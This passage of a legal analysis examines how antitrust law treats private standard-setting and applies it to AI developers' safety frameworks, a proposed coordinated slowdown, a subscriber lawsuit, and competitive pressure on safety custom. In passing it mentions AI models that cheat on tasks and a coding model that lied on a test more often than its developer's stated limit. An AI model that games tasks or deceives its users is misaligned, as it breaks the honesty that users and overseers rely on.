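In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court said that private standard-setting can benefit competition when standards are based on objective expert judgments and procedures prevent members with an economic interest in limiting competition from biasing the result. No court has issued a complete list of safeguards, but the failures in the three cases suggest what this requires in practice.

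| Stage | What went wrong, or allegedly did | A safeguard that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Steel companies enrolled 230 voters for one decision | Limits on each interest's share of the final vote |
| Evidence | The recruits voted without technical documents and gave no reasons | A decision by people who have studied the evidence, with written reasons |
| Interpretation | A competitor helped draft a question, and his co-author answered it | Removing interested officials and publishing every answer |
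| Testing | Competitors influenced the tests for a safety seal | Published tests that an independent laboratory carries out |
| Appeal | The board rejected an appeal because nobody had broken a rule | Power to correct an unfair result even if everyone followed the rules |

The fire association had some good safeguards, including expert panels, a cap on the number of seats each interest could hold, and several levels of appeal. They failed because the cap did not apply to the final vote. After the 1980 meeting, the association amended its rules to prevent a repeat.

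Brennan wrote that an association cannot make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules without proper safeguards, even if the members follow those rules. Allied's lawyer conceded that there would be no immunity if the association had given steel manufacturers a veto.

It also matters whether anyone has to obey the standard. In a passage that later courts have quoted, the federal appeals court in Chicago said that a trade association does not violate antitrust law by giving out information if it "does not constrain others to follow its recommendations". But advice can have much the same effect as a constraint, as when Hardin's reply, which was only advice, helped to ruin Hydrolevel.

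Small companies may be at a disadvantage even when nobody cheats. The Second Circuit cited research warning that private standards bodies may not give small businesses, workers and consumers enough of a say. A company with forty employees can rarely spare someone to sit on a committee for years. If it stays away, its larger competitors may write a standard that suits them simply because they know their own products best.

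### When officials do the damage

In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court left open whether a company that influences a private standard is immune from antitrust liability when the harm comes from officials adopting that standard. The Ninth Circuit held in *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* (1994) that the company is immune, even if it lied.

Sessions repaired leaking underground fuel tanks by cutting them open and coating the inside with epoxy. The repair cost about as much as a new tank but saved the owner the expense of digging up the old one and installing the replacement. Joor made new steel tanks. Its president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for a subcommittee of the Western Fire Chiefs Association, a private body that published a model fire code.

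The subcommittee had asked Robbins to review the rules on the depth and location of tanks, but he also campaigned against lining. He told the subcommittee that lining was unsafe, that it would void a tank's safety certification, and that the association might be liable for allowing it. The trial court later found that he had knowingly made false statements. After Sessions's representatives gave a presentation and left the room, Robbins persuaded the subcommittee to require the removal of leaking tanks, which in effect banned lining. The members agreed unanimously, although they knew he had a financial interest. The association's main committee approved the change with little or no discussion, and the full association adopted it in 1981. Local fire officials began to refuse Sessions permits, and its business declined sharply.

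Joor at first won without a trial, and in 1987 the Ninth Circuit largely agreed. The Supreme Court set that decision aside so that the lower courts could reconsider the case in light of *Allied Tube*. After a trial without a jury, the judge ruled that Robbins's deception was not a valid effort to influence government and held Joor liable.

In 1994 the Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment too. Indian Head had recovered damages for the stigma its product suffered from being excluded from the code, in places where plastic conduit was legal, but Sessions had not shown that it lost any customers in places where officials still allowed lining. All its proven losses came from officials' refusal to issue permits. The court would not examine whether Robbins's lies had caused those refusals, because that would have required it to investigate the officials' reasons for their decisions. One judge dissented,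 agreeing with the trial court.

Only fire chiefs and other government employees could cast the final vote on the model fire code, whereas Allied's own recruits had voted on the electrical code. The fire chiefs' procedure was better in that respect, but a competitor's false claims still got through it. Restricting the vote to neutral people therefore gives little protection if they approve a subcommittee's work without checking it.

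Because the Ninth Circuit's reasoning separates official harm from market harm, a competitor that persuades a standards body is, oddly, least exposed to damages when governments follow that body most closely. Suppose a private code costs a company $10 million in sales, with $7 million lost in cities whose officials refuse permits and $3 million in cities where its product is legal but customers avoid it. On the court's reasoning, the company can recover only for the $3 million, which becomes $9 million after trebling. If the remaining cities then adopt the code, the company may lose more sales, but it can't recover for any of the new losses.

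The Sixth Circuit applied similar reasoning to septic systems in *Geomatrix, LLC v. NSF International* (2023). NSF International is a private standards body, and at least 37 states had adopted its Standard 40 for household systems in their regulations. Manufacturers, state officials, consumers and NSF employees sit on the committee that oversees the standard. Most systems treat wastewater inside a tank, but Geomatrix's product treated it in the drain field outside. NSF certified the product in 2014.

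Geomatrix alleged that its competitors then conspired with NSF to drive such systems out of the market. In September 2017 an NSF employee circulated a paper suggesting a separate standard for them. According to the complaint, competitors dominated the committee's discussions, falsely accused the systems of clogging, and proposed moving them to a standard that only one state had adopted. Most states refused to approve Geomatrix's product, and in 2018 the company gave up its certification.

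The court asked what harm Geomatrix had suffered and whether its main cause was government or private conduct. If government conduct was the main cause, the defendants are immune. If private conduct was the main cause, they may still be immune if the harm was incidental to a valid effort to influence government. These questions came partly from a case in which the American Bar Association had denied accreditation to a law school. Certain states' own rules kept the school's students from taking their bar examinations.

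Geomatrix lost at the first stage, before trial. NSF had never changed Standard 40, and Geomatrix's product was still eligible for certification, but state regulators had kept the product off the market. The court accepted that the alleged disparagement might also have done some direct damage to the product's reputation, but considered this incidental. It added that the result might have been different if Geomatrix had not needed state approval. Geomatrix's lawyers argued at the hearing that NSF had packed its committees, which would have brought the case closer to *Allied Tube*, but they had not put this in the complaint.

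The two appeals courts also had to decide whether companies could be liable under state law for conduct that antitrust law protects. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that Robbins's lies had no real claim to constitutional protection, but predicted that California's courts would still refuse damages for losses caused by officials' decisions. The Sixth Circuit also rejected Geomatrix's state claims, partly by extending *Noerr* immunity to them. Judge Murphy agreed that those claims failed, but disagreed that the immunity should cover fraud. In his view, *Noerr* interpreted the Sherman Act and did not create a constitutional right to deceive the government. If other judges agree, a company that lies to a standards body could be immune from antitrust claims but still have to pay its competitor for fraud.

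## How antitrust law applies to AI safety frameworks and joint safety work

Suppose the forty-person lab in the bottling-plant case sues the leading developers. Insurers, customers and its lawyer all expect it to test its models as those developers do, and the cost is ruining it. Its chances under the Sherman Act depend mostly on what the developers did together, and much less on how much the testing costs.

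### One company publishes its own framework

A company that writes and publishes a framework alone has made no agreement with anyone, so the lab could not bring a claim under section 1. It could allege monopolisation or attempted monopolisation under section 2. To prove an attempt, it would have to show anticompetitive conduct, an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success.

The claim would probably fail on market power, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers. The lab would also struggle to show improper conduct. A truthful account of a company's own tests gives buyers useful information, even if the company hopes it will make them distrust its rivals. False statements are easier to condemn, but several federal appeals courts presume that a company's false claims about a rival do little harm to competition, since the rival can answer them. The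 lab might therefore do better to sue for false advertising.

A lab without a safety framework has a stronger antitrust case if a contract between other companies makes having one a condition. For example, a leading developer might offer a cloud company early access to its models if the cloud company agrees not to host labs that lack a similar framework. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies because this is an agreement, but the excluded lab would still have to show that it could not easily rent computers elsewhere.

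### Several companies copy it

Competitors may watch one another and do the same thing without breaking section 1, as long as each decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and hold back upstart competitors. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because the complaint merely asserted an agreement and described parallel conduct that each company had its own reasons to engage in.

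AI developers have reasons to adopt similar safety practices even without an agreement. State laws require the largest developers to publish frameworks, and any developer might fear a lawsuit after an accident. To survive a motion to dismiss, a lab suing them would need to allege facts that are hard to explain without an agreement. For example, four companies might adopt the same unusual three-week testing period within days of a private meeting, although each would lose customers if the others did not follow.

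The lab could cite the commitments that sixteen companies made at Seoul in 2024 as evidence of an agreement, since they all accepted the same text. But that text left each company to write its own framework and choose its own thresholds, so the lab would not have shown a restraint that raised its costs.

### An industry body issues a joint standard

Agreement is much easier to prove if leading developers vote for a common standard. A lab suing them would then have to win under the rule of reason, which courts now usually apply in three steps. First, the lab must show that the standard substantially harmed competition in a defined market. Second, the developers must show that the standard benefits competition. If they do, the lab can still win by showing that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

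Many claims would fail at the first step, because several large developers would still compete for a lab's customers if it closed. A coalition of small developers that had kept prices down would have a stronger case.

At the second step, the developers could argue that a common test lets buyers compare models. How much weight a court would give to protecting people who buy nothing in this market, such as the bottling plant's owner, is less clear. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. Developers would do better to argue that their standard improves the information on which companies compete.

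The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious body to issue such a standard, but so far it has mostly described what its members do. The Forum presents *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* as a survey of common practice, which is very different from the electrical code in *Allied Tube*. The comparison below covers how well the Forum would do if it began to write binding standards.

| Safeguard | The Forum's position |
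|---|---|
| Balance of interests | Its six members are all large technology companies, with no insurers, customers or small developers among them |
| Open admission | When it was founded in 2023, membership was for organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a commitment to safety |
| Published reasons | Its reports explain the methods its members use and where they disagree |
| Openness about joint work | Its members have an agreement to share information, but few details are public |
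| Freedom to depart | The survey leaves each developer to choose its own thresholds |

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) is the source for the list of members and the point about information-sharing. Balance is the weakest item. An appeals process would not fix this, because companies with similar commercial interests would still hold every final vote. Meta's membership helps a little, since its framework explicitly considers the release of open weights, but Meta can afford tests that a small open-weight developer cannot. The Forum itself says that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public discussion and input from a range of interested people.

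If the Forum's members all agreed to compare new models with the tools of 2021, a newcomer might need expensive safeguards for a model that does nothing more than those its larger competitors already sell. The members could reply that a fixed comparison date stops risk from gradually rising. Both arguments are reasonable, so a court would probably give great weight to who took part in the decision.

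### What the 2004 Act protects

Congress gave standards bodies some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason instead of condemning it automatically. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work owes a successful plaintiff only actual losses, instead of three times that amount.

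To qualify, the body must develop voluntary consensus standards through procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Act covers writing a standard, interpreting it, and using it to certify products. It does not cover fixing prices, dividing up markets, or exchanging commercial information that the standard does not require.

The Forum would struggle to meet the balance requirement with its present membership. It could admit other interests, or ask an established standards body to do the drafting. But the Act's definition of a standards organisation excludes the companies that take part in it, and the Act keeps participants that stand to benefit directly fully liable. If the lab proved losses of $5 million, a body that had given notice would owe $5 million, while the developers that had rigged the body's vote would owe $15 million.

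If the Act had applied to the boiler society's misleading reply in Hydrolevel's case, and the society had given notice, the damages it faced would have fallen by two-thirds. McDonnell & Miller, which used the reply against a competitor, would have received no reduction.

The statute that the 2004 Act amended protects joint research more broadly, because it gives the same two benefits to the companies themselves. Two labs that jointly built a test for hacking ability might qualify. The statute probably would not protect an agreement between them to slow their other research, because it generally excludes restrictions on what partners do outside the joint project.

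### Refusing to deal with developers that do not comply

Companies face far more antitrust risk if they agree to punish developers that ignore a standard than if they only agree on the standard, because courts examine joint enforcement more strictly, according to a footnote in *Allied Tube* (Justia's text).

Three of the Forum's members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rent out the computers on which other companies train and run models. If they agreed not to rent to any lab that had not passed a Forum test, a lab that sued would have to prove the agreement, since each company may refuse a customer for its own reasons. The lab would also want the court to treat the boycott as automatically illegal. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), which concerned a shop expelled from a buying cooperative, it would generally have to show that the group has market power or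 controls something competitors need. The three companies' computing capacity might meet that requirement. But if smaller cloud companies had enough capacity to spare, the court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the lab could lose.

The boycotters could not excuse themselves simply by proving that the lab was careless, because enforcing tort law is a job for courts. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and argued that the copying was wrongful under state law. The Supreme Court answered that even this would not entitle them to combine to suppress it.

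That case has a parallel in distillation, where one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. OpenAI can warn Anthropic about a suspicious customer and leave Anthropic to decide for itself, but if every leading developer promises to ban any company that one of them names, the arrangement starts to look like the Guild's. The developers have a stronger justification than the dressmakers did, though, because the customer may have broken each developer's terms of service.

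### When a jury adopts the standard

In most of these cases, the lab's losses would come partly from negligence law. If a jury treats an industry standard as reasonable care, Noerr immunity for the companies that wrote the standard could depend on whether a private group or the government harmed the lab. *Allied Tube*, *Sessions* and *Geomatrix* did not involve a standard that a jury had adopted, so the arguments on both sides are untested.

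The developers would say that courts are part of government. A damages judgment uses state power to change behaviour, and the Supreme Court has accepted in other areas of law that such judgments can regulate a company much as a statute does. According to Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr-Pennington To Private Standard-Setting Organization*, the court in *Geomatrix* blamed the loss on the state regulators because they, not the standards body, made the final decision. A jury also makes its own decision. It can reject an industry's standard as too strict or too lax, and the lab can argue against the standard in front of the jury, an opportunity Carlon did not have once the steel companies had filled the hall.

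The lab would answer that a verdict binds only the parties, and the next jury may disagree, whereas a code adopted by state officials becomes law for everyone. The jury hears about custom as a fact about how private companies behave. If those companies created the custom by agreement, it seems odd for them to gain immunity because someone else's expert witness described it accurately. The immunity also exists to protect people who petition the government, and the developers may have had no part in the bottling-plant trial and so petitioned no one.

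The developers' argument seems stronger for losses that a judgment directly causes, and the lab's argument seems stronger for almost all other losses. Suppose the lab pays $1 million to the plant's owner under a court order, spends $500,000 on tests because its lawyer fears the next jury, and loses $1.5 million in sales to banks that insist on the industry standard. The lost sales resemble the harm for which Indian Head recovered. The $1 million is the hardest to recover, both because of immunity and because few judges would let a company make its competitors pay the damages it owes for its own carelessness.

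The $500,000 for tests is the difficult part of the claim, because the lab is spending it in response to what a court might do, and no official has ordered it to do anything. In *Sessions*, by contrast, officials had refused permits. If the lab proved an antitrust violation and recovered for both the tests and the lost sales, it would receive $6 million after trebling, or $4.5 million if it recovered only for the lost sales.

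Deception could change the result. *Allied Tube* notes that a company that misleads a court does not necessarily get the immunity available to a deceptive political campaign. A leading developer that had its expert exaggerate to a court how widely the industry followed its practice would therefore run a greater risk than one that told a senator the same thing.

### The request for a waiver

These issues were mostly theoretical until September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed that leading developers slow down together. The second of his plan's three steps was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally challenging without government support. He asked the government to mediate or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations"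 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. He and Amodei may have been thinking of different kinds of work. Altman is probably right about many exchanges of test results and incident reports, which need not restrict what anyone sells. But Amodei's caution looks justified for an agreement on how fast to improve competing products.

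Anthropic had raised the subject well before its rivals were discussing a slowdown. In a 2024 submission to a federal agency, which Felstead quotes, it asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination existing law permits. This was a more modest request than asking for a waiver, because guidance explains the law without changing it.

In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill to let labs cooperate against security threats. In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill on AI security, arguing that antitrust law should not deter legitimate joint work. Some senators also tried to attach an antitrust exemption to that year's defence legislation, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. A law that lets labs share warnings about theft would not necessarily let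 them agree to slow development.

Anything broader faced political opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and relief from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, much more than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had publicly described.

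### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they seek treble damages and an injunction under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

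The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the companies' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted it by responding favourably the same day. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

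The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. This seems to be the weakest part of their case. Careful companies ask for permission when the law is unclear, and they would stop doing so if courts treated these requests as admissions.

Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes actual joint work, but they would still have to show what that work was. If engineers were comparing methods for detecting misaligned models, that would not be an agreement to slow anything down. OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period might suggest a common plan, but they are different measures, and each company had its own safety reasons. The defendants would have a good argument for dismissal under *Twombly* unless the plaintiffs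 could describe a definite commitment.

The plaintiffs have been careful about immunity and do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, or to any company slowing down alone. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but that omission may matter little, because under the *Professional Engineers* decision a sincere fear of competition's effects would not justify an agreement to restrain competition.

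Damages would also be hard to estimate. If a slowdown made each of 10 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less, the loss would be $10 million a month before trebling. But arriving at such a figure would require estimating how good the models would otherwise have become, and when. As of early December 2026, no ruling in the case had been reported.

The suit has little to do with raising rivals' costs. If the leading developers improved their models more slowly, the forty-person lab could catch up more easily. Under *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), competitors generally cannot recover for a conspiracy that limits output or raises prices, because they benefit from it. The natural plaintiffs are therefore subscribers.

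### Exemption, guidance or neither

Felstead makes the fullest argument for clearer legal permission for labs to cooperate on safety. Labs that compete hard may neglect safety, and the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage them from cooperating, even if the case would fail. The paper lists useful joint work, including testing one another's models, reporting near-misses, and sharing computing power with labs that could not otherwise afford enough safety tests. It proposes new legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information-sharing, along with guidance from regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, so the law has not prevented all such work, but lawyers may have stopped other projects before they became public.

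Felstead's list also includes an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. Such an agreement needs permission far more than shared testing does, because it directly limits what competitors produce. Calling both "collaboration" makes an exemption sound narrower than it might be.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026), Hanley and Rao dismiss the companies' call for an antitrust exemption as a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is easier to defend for a broad exemption than for a narrow one, because a company that only wanted to exchange test results would have little use for immunity from claims about restricting output. But Amodei had openly asked for a slower pace, so wanting legal cover does not by itself show a hidden motive.

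In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. The experts weighed whether existing law already allows such cooperation or the agencies need to give clearer guidance. One answer the Chamber offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety work. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

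Guidance is overdue. In 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were working on an update in July. Labs could learn from new guidelines which exchanges the agencies consider harmless, but private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue over those exchanges.

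*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state can authorise safety coordination despite federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not reach restraints that a state imposes as its own policy. When private companies carry out the policy, however, the state must clearly authorise the restraint and actively supervise it. California could not shield the leading developers from antitrust law simply by telling them to write their own rules and leaving them unsupervised.

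The scope of any exemption matters more to the forty-person lab than whether Congress or a state grants it. If the exemption covered only sharing test results and incident reports, the lab could still sue over rigged standards and boycotts, and its tests might become cheaper. It would lose those claims if the exemption covered any agreement made in the name of safety.

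## How weaker safety practice can lower the custom

Ordinary competition can lead developers to spend less on safety, even without an illegal agreement. Suppose five labs each run the $400,000 filter from the earlier example, which prevents $600,000 of expected damage a year. One lab drops it, cuts its price and wins customers who add $300,000 a year to its profit. It is now $700,000 a year better off, so it would still gain on average even if it had to pay for every attack the filter would have stopped.

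The other four are losing customers, so they drop the filter too, and nobody has a price advantage any more. Together the labs save $2 million a year, while outsiders such as the bottling plant's owner face another $3 million of expected damage. Each lab can also tell a jury that it did what the whole industry does. If that argument defeats half of the claims, a lab that restored the filter would spend $400,000 to save only $300,000 in damages. It would also have to charge more than its competitors or accept a lower profit.

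Real safeguards can add significant costs. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to improve its product.

A company may also weaken its practice without dropping any safeguard, by deciding that its model is not dangerous enough to need one. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety framework, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

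Precautions that protect customers will probably survive competition better than those that protect third parties. Customers will pay for a safeguard that stops an AI agent from deleting their own files, but they have little reason to pay for one that protects a stranger's factory.

### Best, typical and weakest practice

How far weaker safety practice lowers the standard of care depends on which companies the court looks at. Suppose nine developers test each new model for hacking ability for 20, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 0 and 0 days. The two that test for ten days then cut back to five.

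| Testing time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Longest | 20 days | 20 days |
| Median | 10 days | 5 days |
| Shortest | 0 days | 0 days |

An expert describing typical practice would now report half as much testing, although the most and least careful developers have changed nothing. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the plaintiff could still point to the developer that tests for 20 days and argue that the extra days are worth their cost. The defendant would cite the two developers that run no tests to argue that the industry has no settled custom.

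The definition of the industry can matter even more. If the court also counted ten small labs that run no tests, 12 of the 19 developers would do no testing and the median would be zero days. The forty-person lab would therefore want a broad definition of the industry, and so would a leading developer that had tested for only five days.

### What the framework scores measure

Outsiders rarely know how long a company tests its models, but they can read what it promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the group SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions, with the four areas weighted equally. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it does not address, and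 firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, while Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 per cent. Each part of that total comes from a commitment that some company has already made, so a plaintiff could cite the total to argue that better promises are feasible. The best scores add up to 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods for it.

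A company other than the leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest on 16 of the criteria. But a company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to keep the promise.

The researchers graded only documents, against a deliberately ambitious benchmark, so a median of 18 per cent doesn't mean that the typical company takes 18 per cent of reasonable care. A company would score badly if it had strong safeguards but didn't publish them, and could score well even if it broke its promises. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual summary of test results, although it had committed to sharing them. Graders can also disagree about what counts as a partial commitment. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company that works with the government of the United Arab Emirates and came third.

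The researchers rescored companies that changed their frameworks during the assessment, including xAI and Google DeepMind. They finished before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for the earlier version.

Tests of models' behaviour avoid the problem of unkept promises, but they don't measure a company's care either. Suppose a test finds that one company's newest model cheats on 1 per cent of tasks and its cheapest model on 8 per cent, while a competitor's model cheats on half. The same people may have taken the same care over the first company's two models, even though one cheats eight times as often as the other, so the competitor's higher rate may not mean that it took less care.

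Negligence depends on what a company did, given what it knew or should have known. A model's cheating rate does not by itself show whether its developer was careful, because the rate also depends on luck. A high rate might still help a plaintiff prove that a danger was foreseeable. If a company knew that its agent cheated in half of all runs and sold it for unsupervised work anyway, it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an accident.

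### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some developers have written the downward pressure into their frameworks by reserving the right to relax their safeguards because of what competitors do, or by measuring their own risk against competitors' models.

| Company | Date | What competitors' conduct changes | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower safeguards if another developer builds or releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer |
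| Google DeepMind | September 2025, kept in April 2026 | It may count its added risk as low if similar public models have few safeguards | It must still judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| Meta | February 2025 | Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | A similar model elsewhere may keep Meta's below the threshold |
| Anthropic, old version | May 2025 | It might lower required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones | Its own contribution to the risk would have to be small |
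| Anthropic, new version | February 2026, last revised in July | It commits to delay only when it has a clear lead or its competitors are also safe | It may still choose to pause in other circumstances |
| xAI | August 2025 | It describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" | With this much discretion, it hardly needs a clause about competitors |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the strictest conditions for weakening safeguards. Suppose three companies' filters block 90, 70 and 40 per cent of dangerous requests. OpenAI's clause might let the first company reduce its figure, but only to a level above 40 per cent. The company would also have to tell the public about the reduction, and it could not act on a rumour about a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still attracted criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

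Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets no such floor. It lists competitors' safeguards among several considerations for deciding whether a release is acceptable, and the passage does not require the company to announce when those safeguards are decisive. The company may also judge its protection of model weights adequate if it matches the security of similar models. SaferAI's researchers found no comparable allowance for competitors in the February 2025 version.

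There is a respectable reason for these comparisons. If criminals can already use a model that blocks 40 per cent of their requests, a stronger filter on another model may mostly send them elsewhere. The earlier example assumed that criminals would not switch models. If they did, and the other four labs had no filter, one lab's $400,000 filter might prevent only $100,000 of damage, and under Hand's formula the lab could reasonably leave it out. Each of the five labs could make the same argument, even though five filters together would cost $2 million and prevent $3 million of damage. Courts judge negligence one defendant at a time, so they could excuse all five labs. A court could avoid this by refusing to count other companies' carelessness in a defendant's favour.

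The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a clause that can raise the custom. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it for the same cost or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match or exceed it, though it does not promise to delay a release in the meantime. This is roughly how a good custom should spread, with attention to cost. The policy also recommends that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work when deciding who must submit safety analyses. A company trying to burden those developers would be unlikely to recommend this.

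### The charge that the leaders have retreated

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accuses each of the three leading developers of walking back or working around its safety commitments. Gallagher describes the main incidents.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said that this rating required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its users' wishes. OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also act alone for long periods. The critics have the better reading, because the framework requires a report on such safeguards if a model rates High in any tracked category. OpenAI's reading has some support, since the requirement appears beside the risk category for models that act alone for long periods.

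The same month, Google released an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new assessment after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google published a report on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would make the first explanation wrong. This is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it.

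Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic openly replaced this commitment with plans it expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic said that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

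*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, argues that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones. A critic on LessWrong replied that the old policy read as unconditional. Both are partly right, because the old policy allowed for competitors' weaker safeguards, but a reader of its opening summary would have expected Anthropic to stop. Anthropic had also begun retreating earlier. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that it had dropped a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

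xAI, which is not one of the three leaders, said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent on that test. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Custom consists of what companies do, though, and some of their practices became stricter over the same period. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described new monitoring and security measures that were affecting how fast the company developed models. Google DeepMind's April revision raised its security standard against insiders and well-resourced criminals, although *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the revision for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Anthropic's new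 policy requires outside review of some of its risk reports and lets the reviewers publish their criticisms, except for confidential information.

The record therefore supports the narrower charge that the leading developers have made their promises easier to change or reinterpret. This makes a later decline in their safeguards harder to detect and leaves the plant's expert with less to quote, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards have become weaker overall.

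### Why a careful company may promise little

A plaintiff can quote a company's safety framework against it, which gives the company a reason to write a vague one. Suppose one lab promises three weeks of testing and does two, while another promises "appropriate testing" and does one. The first lab took more care, but it has to explain to a jury why it broke a specific promise.

Publishing numerical estimates of the danger they create, as Collman and colleagues want developers to do, is especially risky for developers legally. A lab that published a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $60 million attack would give a plaintiff two of the three terms in Hand's formula, the probability and size of the loss. None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study published probability or severity scores for the risks it had modelled. Ramakrishnan considers it a serious defect of tort law that liability can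 discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that only they are in a position to find.

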